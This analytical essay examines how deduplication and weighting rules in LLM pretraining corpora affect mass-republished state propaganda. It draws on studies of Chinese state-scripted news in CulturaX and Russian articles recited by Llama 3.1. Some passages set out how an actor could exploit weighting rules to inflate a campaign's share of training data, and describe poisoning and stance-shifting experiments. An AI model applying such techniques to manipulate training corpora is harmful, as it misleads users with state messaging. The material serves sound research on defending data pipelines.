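Fang and colleagues got their best result, 46.1 and 46.0, by ranking each page on both its number of copies and a quality classifier's score, then using whichever rank was worse, so a page had to do well on both. Ranking by the number of copies alone gave 41.7 and 28.5, the same as removing all duplicates. That match is odd given the result for pages with seven or more duplicates, and it makes it hard to know how well copy counts work without a classifier.

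*K2-V2* gives a more intuitive reason. Small clusters in its data are typically pages that someone maintains, such as a staff list updated over the years, and the developers consider the number of years a page persists a simple but effective sign of quality. However, the largest clusters, which are mostly templates, get the highest weight.

Penedo and colleagues object to this in *FineWeb2*. They checked what share of documents their quality filters removed at each cluster size. In most of the languages they examined, the share was high for pages with no copies, lower for pages with some, and high again for the most copied pages. They therefore derive the weights from the filters. Cluster sizes with a removal rate above the overall rate get a weight of 1, and the size with the lowest removal rate gets 10. The others fall in between. If g is the overall removal rate, r the rate for a given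 cluster size and m the lowest rate, linear interpolation gives

weight = 1 + 9 × (g − r) / (g − m)

For example, if the filters remove 60% of all documents, 45% of those in clusters of the best size and 50% of those in clusters of some other size, that other size gets a weight of 1 + 9 × 10/15 = 7. An article with thousands of copies would get a weight of 10 under TxT360's rule and probably 1 under FineWeb2's.

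None of this evidence distinguishes copying by people who found a page useful from copying by people who were paid to spread it. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they would not reveal the difference.

An actor who knew the rules could also exploit them. Under TxT360's rule, many texts with a few copies each get much more total weight than one text copied many times. Suppose the actor can place 1,000 articles, and the crawler captures each one once. If all 1,000 are the same article, their total weight is 8. If they are all different, it is 1,000. If they are 500 different articles, each on two sites, it is 1,500, because a document with two copies counts three times.

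### Reducing the weight of repeated text without deleting it

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* tested three ways of handling repeated passages of at least 50 tokens: cutting the passage out, dropping the whole document if too much of it was repeated, and leaving the text unchanged but computing no loss on the repeated part. With the last method, called masking, the model still reads the passage as context but isn't directly trained to predict it.

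Masking a ministry's statement that is quoted in hundreds of articles should greatly reduce how much the model memorizes it. The model would still train on all the surrounding text, including an editor's introduction that endorses the statement or a reporter's paragraph that disputes it, with the statement itself available as context. If the statement were deleted instead, the model would train on the same commentary without the text it refers to.

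The sampling code in Fang and colleagues' paper is in effect another soft method. If a document has c copies and the developer wants one, the code includes each copy with probability 1/c, so the expected number included is 1. Any particular document may still end up with no copies or with several. The chance of none is (1 − 1/c)^c, which is about 37% for large c. Over thousands of documents, this has the same average effect as keeping one copy of each.

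One could also choose a setting between removing all duplicates and removing none. For instance, if each of an article's c copies had a weight of 1/√c, an article with 10,000 copies would have 100 times the total weight of a report that appeared once.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, uses weights that rise in proportion to cluster size but stop rising for very large clusters, which its developers regard as likely spam or boilerplate. They store the weights alongside the text and let users decide whether to apply them. Their software can also keep every duplicate and record its cluster and the cluster's size. Researchers could use such a corpus to train models on the same text under different deduplication rules and compare the models' answers on a disputed subject.

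### One story on 1,000 sites

To see how much these rules differ for a mass-republished message, suppose a story runs on 1,000 sites. Of these, 600 carry nearly identical text, 300 include long passages of it in otherwise different articles, and 100 carry a thorough rewording. If Common Crawl captures every page in 20 snapshots, the total is 20,000 documents.

The example assumes that the pages don't change between captures, that they all pass the other filters, and that developers assign documents to shards at random. It also assumes that every rule puts the 600 near-identical pages in one cluster and never matches any of the other 400 to a different site's page. Deduplicating within each snapshot leaves 1 + 300 + 100 = 401 documents per snapshot, or 8,020 from all 20 snapshots. Deduplicating across snapshots leaves 401 in total.

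| Rule | Near-identical | Sharing passages | Reworded | Total | Reworded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| Within each snapshot (FineWeb) | 20 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,020 | 25% |
| Within 100 shards (DCLM-Baseline) | 100 | about 5,460 | about 1,820 | about 7,380 | 25% |
| Exact copies everywhere, near copies within 32 shards (Dolma 3) | 32 | 300 | 100 | 432 | 23% |
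| Across all snapshots | 1 | 300 | 100 | 401 | 25% |
| Across all snapshots, with TxT360's weights | 10 | 1,500 | 500 | 2,010 | 25% |
| Across all snapshots, with FineWeb2's weights at their most favourable | 1 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,001 | 25% |

The DCLM row is surprisingly high because sharding scatters the 20 captures of a page across about 18 shards on average, and each of those shards keeps one. The Dolma 3 row excludes the later quality-based repeats, and neither row accounts for the removal of repeated passages and paragraphs.

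In the TxT360 row, the 600 near-identical sites together have 12,000 captures and share a weight of 10, while the other 400 pages each have 20 captures and a weight of 5. If the count left out exact copies removed at an earlier stage, the weights could be as low as 8 and 1, for a total of 408. The weights of 10 and 5 are probably closer, because the earlier stage removed only 17% of the documents, compared with about two thirds for Dolma 3, so it must have left most repeat crawls in place.

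The last row assumes that 20 is the best cluster size in the language concerned and that the largest clusters get a weight of 1. In that case, rehydration multiplies what is left of the campaign by about ten, and nearly all of the increase goes to the pages that deduplication failed to match.

Every rule cuts identical copies from 60% of the story's documents to between 0.02% and 7%. The proportion of reworded versions rises from 10% to about 25% under every rule, and pages that share passages make up nearly all the rest.

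Dolma 3's last step would also remove much of the shared passage from the 300 articles, if the passage is longer than 500 bytes. Its developers treat two repeated passages and the text between them as one block if repeated text covers at least 80% of the block, so a sentence changed in the middle of a long copied section is still removed. The number of copies that remain is less clear. The main text of *Olmo 3* describes keeping at least one occurrence, which could leave a copy in each of the 56 or so shards, but the appendix describes removing every occurrence.

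Deduplication also changes the ratio of campaign documents to documents that contradict them. Suppose 40 journalists investigate the story and each publishes an independent report contradicting it, with each report appearing on only one site. The table shows the reports' share of all documents about the story, depending on how long each side's pages stay online.

| Rule | All pages in 20 snapshots | Reports in only 2 | Campaign in only 2 |
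|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 3.8% | 0.4% | 28.6% |
| Within each snapshot | 9.1% | 1.0% | 49.9% |
| Across all snapshots | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Across all snapshots, with TxT360's weights | 9.0% | 5.6% | 14.2% |

If both sides stay online equally long, deduplicating within snapshots produces the same balance as deduplicating across them. Either way, the reports' share more than doubles, because the 600 near-identical pages collapse. But if one side disappears from the web sooner, deduplicating within snapshots strongly favours the side that lasts, and TxT360's weights favour it less strongly.

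That could help either side. Hosting companies may take down a network of fake news sites within months, while the newspapers that exposed it keep their archives open. But a government can keep its news agency's archive online for decades, and an independent newspaper may close, move behind a paywall or block crawlers. In the second case, a developer who treats persistence as a sign of quality would give more weight to the government's version.

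## Chinese state-scripted news in the CulturaX corpus

In May 2026, Waight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX share substantial wording with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, even though the developers of CulturaX had already removed near duplicates. They also found signs that commercial models had trained on such text, and showed that training on it can make a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government. State text that survives deduplication could therefore plausibly influence models, but the study did not vary the deduplication method, so it does not show how much deduplication helped.

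### What the developers had already removed

*CulturaX* combines two older collections of Common Crawl text, mC4 and OSCAR, into a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. Exact copies of documents and lines that recurred across documents had already been removed from mC4, but OSCAR had not been deduplicated at the document level. *CulturaX* filters the combined text and then runs MinHash on each language separately, treating two documents as duplicates if the Jaccard similarity of their five-word sequences is at least 0.8. Finally, it removes documents with the same web address, to catch articles that a publisher had updated too heavily for MinHash to match.

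| After this step | Chinese documents (millions) | English documents (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the sources | 444.4 | 5,783.2 |
| Blocklist of sites | 444.0 | 5,766.1 |
| Quality filters | 258.4 | 3,586.9 |
| MinHash | 222.4 | 3,308.3 |
| Repeated web addresses | 218.6 | 3,241.1 |

MinHash deduplication removed 13.9% of the Chinese documents that had passed CulturaX's filters, compared with 7.8% of the English ones. The last step, deduplication by URL, removed less than 2% of the remaining Chinese documents. It doesn't remove copies of a message posted on different sites, because each copy has its own URL.

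The rule may have been weaker for Chinese than it appears. Chinese has no spaces between words, and *CulturaX* does not explain how the program divided Chinese text into units. If it split the text only at punctuation, each "word" would be a whole clause, and changing one character in every fifth clause would leave no sequence intact.

To preserve text in small languages, the developers also skipped deduplication for any language with fewer than 100,000 documents left after filtering, which was nearly half of the 167 languages. Text that a government published in one of those languages would not go through fuzzy deduplication in this corpus.

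### Matching state news to web pages

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of state-coordinated news. One was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. After the researchers removed duplicates and cleaned the text, 423,134 scripted articles and 198,693 app articles remained.

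They compared these articles with 189,486,611 Chinese documents from CulturaX. (This is fewer than the 218.6 million in the table, probably because they left out text in traditional characters.) For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity of the five-word sequences. This is the same measure that semantic deduplication applies to embeddings, but here each document's list of numbers is simply a count of every sequence in it. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, the formula is

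cosine(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

The researchers counted a web document as a match if its similarity to at least one state article was 0.2 or higher. To choose this cut-off, they had two research assistants read pairs of documents at different levels of similarity and judge whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third source. For pairs between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, and both saw it more often at higher similarity. So about 5% to 14% of matches in this range may be coincidental.

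The 3.1 million matches make up 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 0.04% of all documents in CulturaX, but they are concentrated in political text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. The highest rate was for documents about plenary meetings of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

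State influence probably extends beyond these matches. In a further test, Waight and colleagues compared a 5% sample of the Chinese documents with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the main state news agency, and 89,793 transcripts of the evening news on state television. The match rates were higher for every kind of document. However, Xinhua also publishes a lot of ordinary news, so a match with one of its articles is weaker evidence of a coordinated message.

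*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website, reports that documents matching state-coordinated media are about 41 times as common in the corpus as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That figure counts state text wherever it appears, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. Many other sites copy Wikipedia, and Waight and colleagues note that deduplication may have removed Wikipedia's own page and kept another site's copy. They therefore also matched the text of 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles against the corpus in the same way. These articles matched 0.13% of documents, so by this fairer comparison state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text.

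### The gap between matching and removal

The cut-off for a match is far below the level at which developers remove duplicates. If two documents have the same number of sequences and a cosine similarity of c, they share a fraction c of their sequences, and their Jaccard similarity is

J = c / (2 − c)

For c = 0.2, this gives 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. The CulturaX threshold was 0.8. *EMMA-500* (2024), a paper on another multilingual corpus, used a looser threshold of 0.7, also on five-word sequences. The table converts each threshold into the share of sequences that two equally long documents must have in common.

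| Purpose | Jaccard similarity | Share of sequences in common |
|---|---|---|
| Matching state news (Waight and colleagues) | 0.11 | 20% |
| Removing duplicates (*EMMA-500*) | 0.7 | 82% |
| Removing duplicates (FineWeb) | about 0.75 | 86% |
| Removing duplicates (*CulturaX*) | 0.8 | 89% |

A web page that copies between a fifth and nearly nine tenths of a state article can therefore count as a match but not as a duplicate.

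Pages that reprint the whole article can survive too. Suppose two sites publish the same 500-word article, each surrounded by 100 words of the site's own, such as headlines and links to other stories. If we ignore the few sequences that straddle the boundaries, the pages share 500 sequences out of 700, a Jaccard similarity of 0.71. The CulturaX rule would usually keep both. For an article of this length, the similarity falls below the 0.8 threshold once each page has more than about 62 words of its own. The developers deleted short lines at the end of each document, which often contain footers, but other text around an article would remain.

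The matching method works with far more surrounding text. If a page contains a whole state article, the cosine similarity between the two is the square root of the article's share of the page, so a page 25 times as long as the article still reaches 0.2.

Lowering the removal threshold to 0.11 would delete whole pages just because a fifth of their text came from somewhere else, including independent reports that quote an official statement at length. Removing only the shared passages would suit this kind of copying better. The mC4 pipeline did a simple version of this by removing repeated lines, but that would miss a passage that two sites break into lines differently. Nobody seems to have tested how many of the 3.1 million matches would remain if long repeated passages were found with a suffix-array search and removed.

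### What the matching pages contain

Most of the matching documents are not reprints. The two research assistants judged whether a web document and the state article had the same main subject. At every level of similarity, their most common answer was that at least one of the texts had no main subject, usually because the web document mixed different content from one page.

Waight and colleagues suggest two ways the shared wording entered CulturaX. Common Crawl saves the sites of newspapers that have to carry government scripts. They think it happens more often because standard official phrasing has spread across the Chinese internet, so people writing about a party congress use the same long formulas whether or not anyone instructed them to. In the second case, a match is evidence that the state influences how people write, but not necessarily that someone placed a particular story on many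 sites.

Deduplication may also explain why so few of the matches are reprints. Partial copies make up a larger share of the documents after MinHash than before, as in the example of one story on 1,000 sites. Waight and colleagues searched only the finished corpus. Running the same search on the Chinese parts of mC4 and OSCAR before deduplication would show how many state-coordinated documents MinHash removed. Without that count, we can't tell whether the 3.1 million matches are nearly all of the original ones or a small remnant. They still amount to about five documents for every article in the two state collections, so deduplication did not reduce each message to a single page.

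The matches are also spread over many sites. Only 12.2% came from a known Chinese government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. This is probably an underestimate, since the list of 3,383 news sites was incomplete. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the Beijing committee of the Communist Party, had 4,059. The top ten sites had about 21,400 in total, or 0.7% of all matches, and include a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Giving less weight to official sites would therefore miss most of this text.

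### Testing whether commercial models recite state phrases

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could recite phrases from state news. They used lasso regression to pick 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish the state articles from other Chinese web text, and a similar number typical of the other text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if turning the continuation into the real ending required changing less than 40% of the characters.

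The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates. These rates are weak evidence of how well the models know state news in general, because the researchers chose the phrases that a model was most likely to have memorized.

A model might also complete a phrase because there is only one natural way to end it. To check this, Waight and colleagues looked up the first half of each phrase in a 5% sample of Chinese CulturaX and recorded the different endings. Only about 6% of the state phrases had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. They were also much rarer, with a median of 89 occurrences in the sample, compared with 3,469 for the ordinary phrases. Many of the memorized examples of ordinary text are website disclaimers,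 such as a notice that reprinting an article does not imply endorsement.

If the sample is representative, the count of 89 means that the opening of a typical state phrase on the list occurs about 1,800 times in the full Chinese corpus after deduplication. In the older experiments on memorization, models could reproduce many passages word for word after training on hundreds of copies. Removing duplicate documents does not prevent this repetition, because the same phrase appears in thousands of articles that are otherwise different.

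Because the phrases could have come from speeches or party documents instead of news, the researchers also tested longer passages. They took three consecutive sentences from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. They found 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of them, GPT-3.5 ten, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude 3 Sonnet one.

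Some of these completions are weak evidence of memorization. In four of the 50, the prompt included a photo caption almost identical to the missing sentence, so the model could have copied it. Eight others continue messages of condolence from Xi Jinping about a plane fire in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut, and such messages follow a set form, which makes their wording easier to predict. But Opus exactly reproduced the end of a passage about training legal officials, and several other completions differ from the original by only a few characters. At least some of the models have very probably trained on scripted articles or on documents that quote them at length.

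*Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion website, reports the same test on more recent models. They too completed state phrases more often than general web text, with higher rates in the newer and larger models. Whatever deduplication the developers now use has not stopped their models from reciting these phrases. Larger models memorize more from the same data, so these results do not show that the deduplication is poor.

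### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether state news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had trained on very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with a different set of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles;
- other articles from the same state-controlled newspapers, with a similar mix of topics, years and lengths;
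- documents from CulturaX of similar length, excluding any with a cosine similarity above 0.1 to a state article.

The researchers trained each version on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens and saved a copy after every 6,400 examples. They then fine-tuned every copy, along with the original Llama 2 for comparison, on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions. GPT-4o judged which model's answer was more favourable to China on 144 questions about its leaders, institutions and political system.

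After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of the questions when asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After the full training on scripted news, the model answered no and called China a democracy. The version trained on other state-controlled news also answered no but described the political system as a hybrid, while the version trained on CulturaX text answered yes.

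The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. For example, when asked whether local elections in China are fair, the original model already said that they are to a certain extent, and the model trained on scripted news said that they are, without qualification. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately to check that the result did not depend on comparing pairs, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

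The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a commercial model, for several reasons. The models were trained on the scripted news last, and later text tends to influence a model more than text from early in training. The same researchers urge caution for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The extra training also used nothing but scripted news, whereas only 1.64% of Chinese CulturaX documents even partly match state news. And because Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese, there were few other Chinese texts about politics to offset the scripted news.

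The researchers also used LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Ordinary pretraining updates every parameter, and nobody has shown that the two methods would shift a model's opinions equally. Ordinary pretraining could plausibly have half or twice the effect. However, using a quarter as many added parameters hardly changed the results.

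These limitations apply equally to all three versions, so they don't explain why scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news. That comparison is the strongest part of the experiment, but the researchers matched the articles only on broad topics such as business or local politics, so two articles in the same category could be about quite different things.

Repeated messages in the scripted set could also account for some of the difference in how far the model shifted. Waight and colleagues removed duplicates before choosing 41,517 articles for each of the two news sets. Yet the 6,499 heavily reprinted articles in the scripted set belonged to only 1,788 clusters, which suggests that three or four versions of the same script often remained. The other set probably contained fewer such versions, since newspapers had not written those articles from a shared script.

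A fourth version of the model, trained on one article from each cluster, could separate the effects of repetition and content. If its answers shifted as much as those of the model trained on all the scripted articles, removing the remaining near copies would do little against this kind of news. If they shifted much less, that would be the first direct evidence that deduplication limits such shifts in a model's stance. The researchers did not run this test, though it would need little new data because they had already identified the clusters.

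The newer Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern as Llama 2. Scripted news had a smaller effect when the fine-tuning instructions were translated into Chinese. Post-training also reduced the effect of planted comments in the experiments on company preferences. A commercial assistant whose post-training includes plenty of Chinese might therefore show a smaller shift than these models did.

### Comparing answers across languages and countries

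The effect of scripted news on Llama 2 was strongest in Chinese. It was also large in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker in English. So if commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government when asked about it in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was about another country. With GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges, the figures for China ranged from 68.8% to 88.2% across four models, and the larger model from each company had the larger gap. Questions that real users had asked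 a chatbot or posted on Chinese websites gave similar results.

This gap between the two languages is consistent with state media having influenced the models, but other Chinese text could also produce it. Chinese writers may be more favourable to their government than people who write about China in English. In the training experiment, even CulturaX documents with little or no matching state text made Llama 2's answers more favourable. Removing every matched document from a corpus would therefore probably narrow the gap without closing it.

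The last of the six studies extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked four models about each country's politics in that language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers differed little from the English ones or were slightly more critical.

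The result is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways, including how much text they publish online and how well the models handle their languages. The pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, which rules out the explanation that the models are simply more positive about politics in general in those languages. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for comparison, and when they used other measures of press freedom.

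Developers have since largely retired the models used in the original audits. According to Good Authority, the researchers reran their analyses on newer models, and GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship across 38 countries. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one generation of models. The evidence is still correlational, however, because the newer models probably learned from much of the same web text.

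Even if press control causes the difference, repeated text may explain only part of it. A government that controls the press can spread its own message widely and keep critical articles from being published. Waight and colleagues regard both as ways a state shapes training data, but their audit does not separate their effects. Deduplication addresses only the first, since it can't restore articles that were never published.

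## Russian propaganda articles in Common Crawl and Llama 3.1

Most of the Chinese state text in CulturaX was official phrasing inside otherwise different pages. Russian state articles often reappear whole on other sites, and deduplication should remove those copies much more effectively. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 recited an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, although Meta had deduplicated the model's training data in three different ways. The test was too small to explain why. Most other evidence that chatbots repeat Russian claims comes from assistants that search the web, and deduplicating training data doesn't affect what those searches find.

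### What DFRLab found

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from Russian and Chinese influence operations. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The base model's training data ends in December 2023, and it has not had post-training, which would make recitation harder to detect.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Recited by Llama 3.1 |
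|---|---|---|
| English pages of the Pravda network | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Mostly too recent to test |
| RT article on Ukrainian biolabs, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Recent News, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge news pages | Saved without the article text | No |
| Press releases of the kind Glassbridge sites carry | Saved with their text | Yes, in the examples given |

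The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites in many languages. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), it produces nothing original and republishes material from other pro-Kremlin sources, including state media. DFRLab attributes the network's growth in Common Crawl partly to its sitemaps, files that list a site's pages for crawlers.

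DFRLab expects the 40,000 Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but it could not test this. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* counts 8.26 million English pages from Russia's overt state outlets in FineWeb, about 200 times as many. That count includes repeat crawls, since FineWeb's developers deduplicated each snapshot separately. Removing repeats across snapshots would cut the paper's whole 136-country dataset from 118 million articles to 58 million. If the Russian state pages shrank by the same proportion, they would still outnumber the Pravda pages by about 100 to 1.

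The Pravda sites republish other outlets' work, so deduplication should remove some of their pages. But a rule that keeps the newest copy, like Dolma 3's, could keep a Pravda repost and remove the state outlet's original page.

Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites that look independent. The sites' news pages load the article with JavaScript, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the article text, just as it missed the adverts in the web comment experiments.

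The firms' sites also carry paid press releases, whose text is in the raw page. Llama reproduced almost word for word a release from China's state broadcaster CGTN promoting a documentary on the Iraq War. It also reproduced a company's phone number and web address from another release. Reproducing a text shows that the model trained on some copy of it, but not that the copy came from a Glassbridge page. Companies pay distribution services to place press releases on many sites, and DFRLab's own example comes from PR Newswire, one of the largest of these services.

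### What Meta's deduplication should have done

Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes three rounds of deduplication for web text. Meta first kept only the most recent version of the page at each web address. It then ran MinHash across the entire dataset to remove near duplicates. Finally, it removed lines that occurred more than six times in a bucket of 30 million documents.

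If all 17 captures of the RT article came from one address, the first step of deduplication should have left one. They probably came from several addresses, since Common Crawl released only five snapshots in 2023 and normally saves an address once per snapshot. The extra captures could have come from mirror sites or links with tracking codes. MinHash should then have removed all but one, because the text would have been nearly identical. Either way, Llama should have trained on about one of the 17. DFRLab suggests that Llama recited the article because it was archived so often, but this could be true only if Meta's deduplication failed or other copies survived it.

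The third step probably would not have changed this article. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, Llama's 15 trillion tokens would be about 15 billion documents, or 500 buckets. A line would need about 3,500 evenly spread copies to appear seven times in each bucket. The line filter therefore removes cookie notices and menus, but it could miss a passage with several hundred copies.

In the earlier experiments, models almost never recited text that appeared only once in their training data, but the largest of those models had 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Meta ran a similar test on its own models, counting only exact continuations. For English passages of 50 tokens, the success rate was 0.26% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.60% for the 70-billion one and 1.13% for the 405-billion one. The rate rose with model size but remained low, even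 though the test included text with many copies.

### Why Llama might recite RT but not Reliable Recent News

Copies on other sites are the most plausible explanation for the RT result. For *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, a 2024 report for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues searched for more than 1,500 RT articles from 2023. They found identical or nearly identical text on about 400 domains, including fake local news outlets, a site about grilling and cars, and one connected to a Christian ministry in Texas. EU search results alone contained 3,019 links to such copies, about two per article, and a popular article could have had far more.

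Deduplication by web address does not remove these copies, because each has its own address. MinHash should catch many of them but, as with reprints in CulturaX, it can miss a copy surrounded by enough other text. Meta does not give its MinHash threshold. Its paper describes deduplicating "each data source", so a copy from web data and another from a separate news collection might both have stayed in the training data. DFRLab did not count the biolabs article's copies on other sites, and doing so would be the obvious next step.

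Reliable Recent News (RRN) belongs to Doppelgänger, a Russian operation best known for imitating the websites of European newspapers. EU DisinfoLab, which investigates such operations, dates RRN to spring 2022, when it was called Reliable Russian News. RRN is one of the operation's largest collections of articles and publishes in at least nine languages, according to DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024).

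RRN's 10,000 archived pages are probably thousands of different texts. One research dataset contains about 14,000 articles from RRN and a related site, collected in 2022 and 2023. If the archived pages are mostly distinct articles, Common Crawl saved each one a few times at most, and Llama would have trained on each about once. The contrast with RT would then be consistent with the memorization experiments, since the number of copies of a text matters much more than the number of pages on a site.

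DFRLab's evidence does not justify its conclusion that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs". A model could pick up RRN's claims without being able to recite its articles, and DFRLab did not ask Llama any questions about sanctions or the war.

Meta may also have filtered out RRN before training. It removed domains that it ranked as harmful under its safety standards, and it knew about Doppelgänger, having published a report on the operation in 2022. The paper doesn't list the blocked domains. If RT's site was among them, reposts on other domains would still have passed the filter.

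The Latvian company Tilde blocked domains linked to propaganda, including ones banned in the EU, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). It then sorted that text into 200 topics and dropped those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This must also have removed some honest reporting on the same subjects.

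Language could also matter. Only about 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were multilingual text, so RRN's articles in German, Arabic or Russian were less likely to be included than RT's English articles.

Finally, the difference could be chance. DFRLab does not say how many articles it tested. Suppose Llama had trained on every RRN article and could complete 1.13% of them, Meta's average for short English passages. Twenty attempts would then all fail about 80% of the time:

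0.9887^20 ≈ 0.80

A researcher would need about 61 attempts for an even chance of one success. Reproducing most of an article is harder than completing 50 tokens, and a one-sentence prompt makes success even less likely. Failing to recover RRN text is therefore weak evidence that it was absent. The RT result is much stronger evidence that the article was present, because a model is very unlikely to guess a whole article word for word.

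A better test would take several hundred articles from each source, count each article's copies across Common Crawl, and check whether the completion rate rises with the number of copies left after deduplication. Articles from 2024 would make a good control, since this version of Llama can't have trained on them.

DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 planted documents can compromise a model, but that experiment used a trigger phrase that nothing else in the corpus contradicted. The biolabs claim has at least some competing coverage. DFRLab thinks there is little such coverage outside Russian sources, which would make the claim easier to learn, but it didn't measure how much coverage supports the claim and how much competes with it.

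### Answers that come from web search

Many assistants now use retrieval, which means they search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. A page can influence such an answer within hours of going online, whether or not the model trained on it.

Sometimes the dates alone show that training can't be the reason an AI tool repeats a false claim. On October 20, 2026, a video appeared that falsely accused a US Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. By November 2, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* had reported that AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated the video's claims. Two weeks is far too short for a crawl to collect a claim and for a model to be pretrained on it and released.

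The largest recent study of Russian sources, *LLM grooming, measured*, is also about retrieval. In this report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) asked four assistants the same 54 questions in three languages around Latvia's parliamentary election in October 2026. They collected 18,263 answers and recorded which sources the assistants cited. The second column below includes outlets that hostile states influence but don't own.

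| Language of the question | Answers citing a source hostile states own or influence | Answers citing a source they own |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. The rate for Russian-language answers to the same questions ranged from 16.8% for OpenAI's search service to 57.5% for Gemini. The rate also did not rise before the election, although a campaign aimed at voters might be expected to raise it. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), a summary by an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda, adds that Claude almost completely stopped citing two Russian state outlets shortly before the vote. Such a sudden change probably came from Claude's search or filtering system.

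The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile-source citations. Openly Russian institutions, such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik, appeared much more often, and the most cited source was a Russian-language news site based in Latvia. The covert network seems to make up a small part of both search material and training data.

These percentages measure citations, and an answer can cite a state source without adopting its position. Where the researchers could check the facts, the answers were mostly accurate. Claude, for instance, used Russia's election commission as a source on how Latvian elections work. But retrieval can also shift a model's stance. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports an experiment on territorial disputes in which supplying a model with a country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest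 for articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners.

### Gaps in coverage

Concern about the Pravda network grew after NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). People often cite this figure as evidence that Russia has "groomed" language models by flooding their training data.

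Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute NewsGuard's findings in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the peer-reviewed *Misinformation Review*. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure ones, and counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each one in two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Almost all of the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, in answers to very specific prompts that closely matched Pravda stories.

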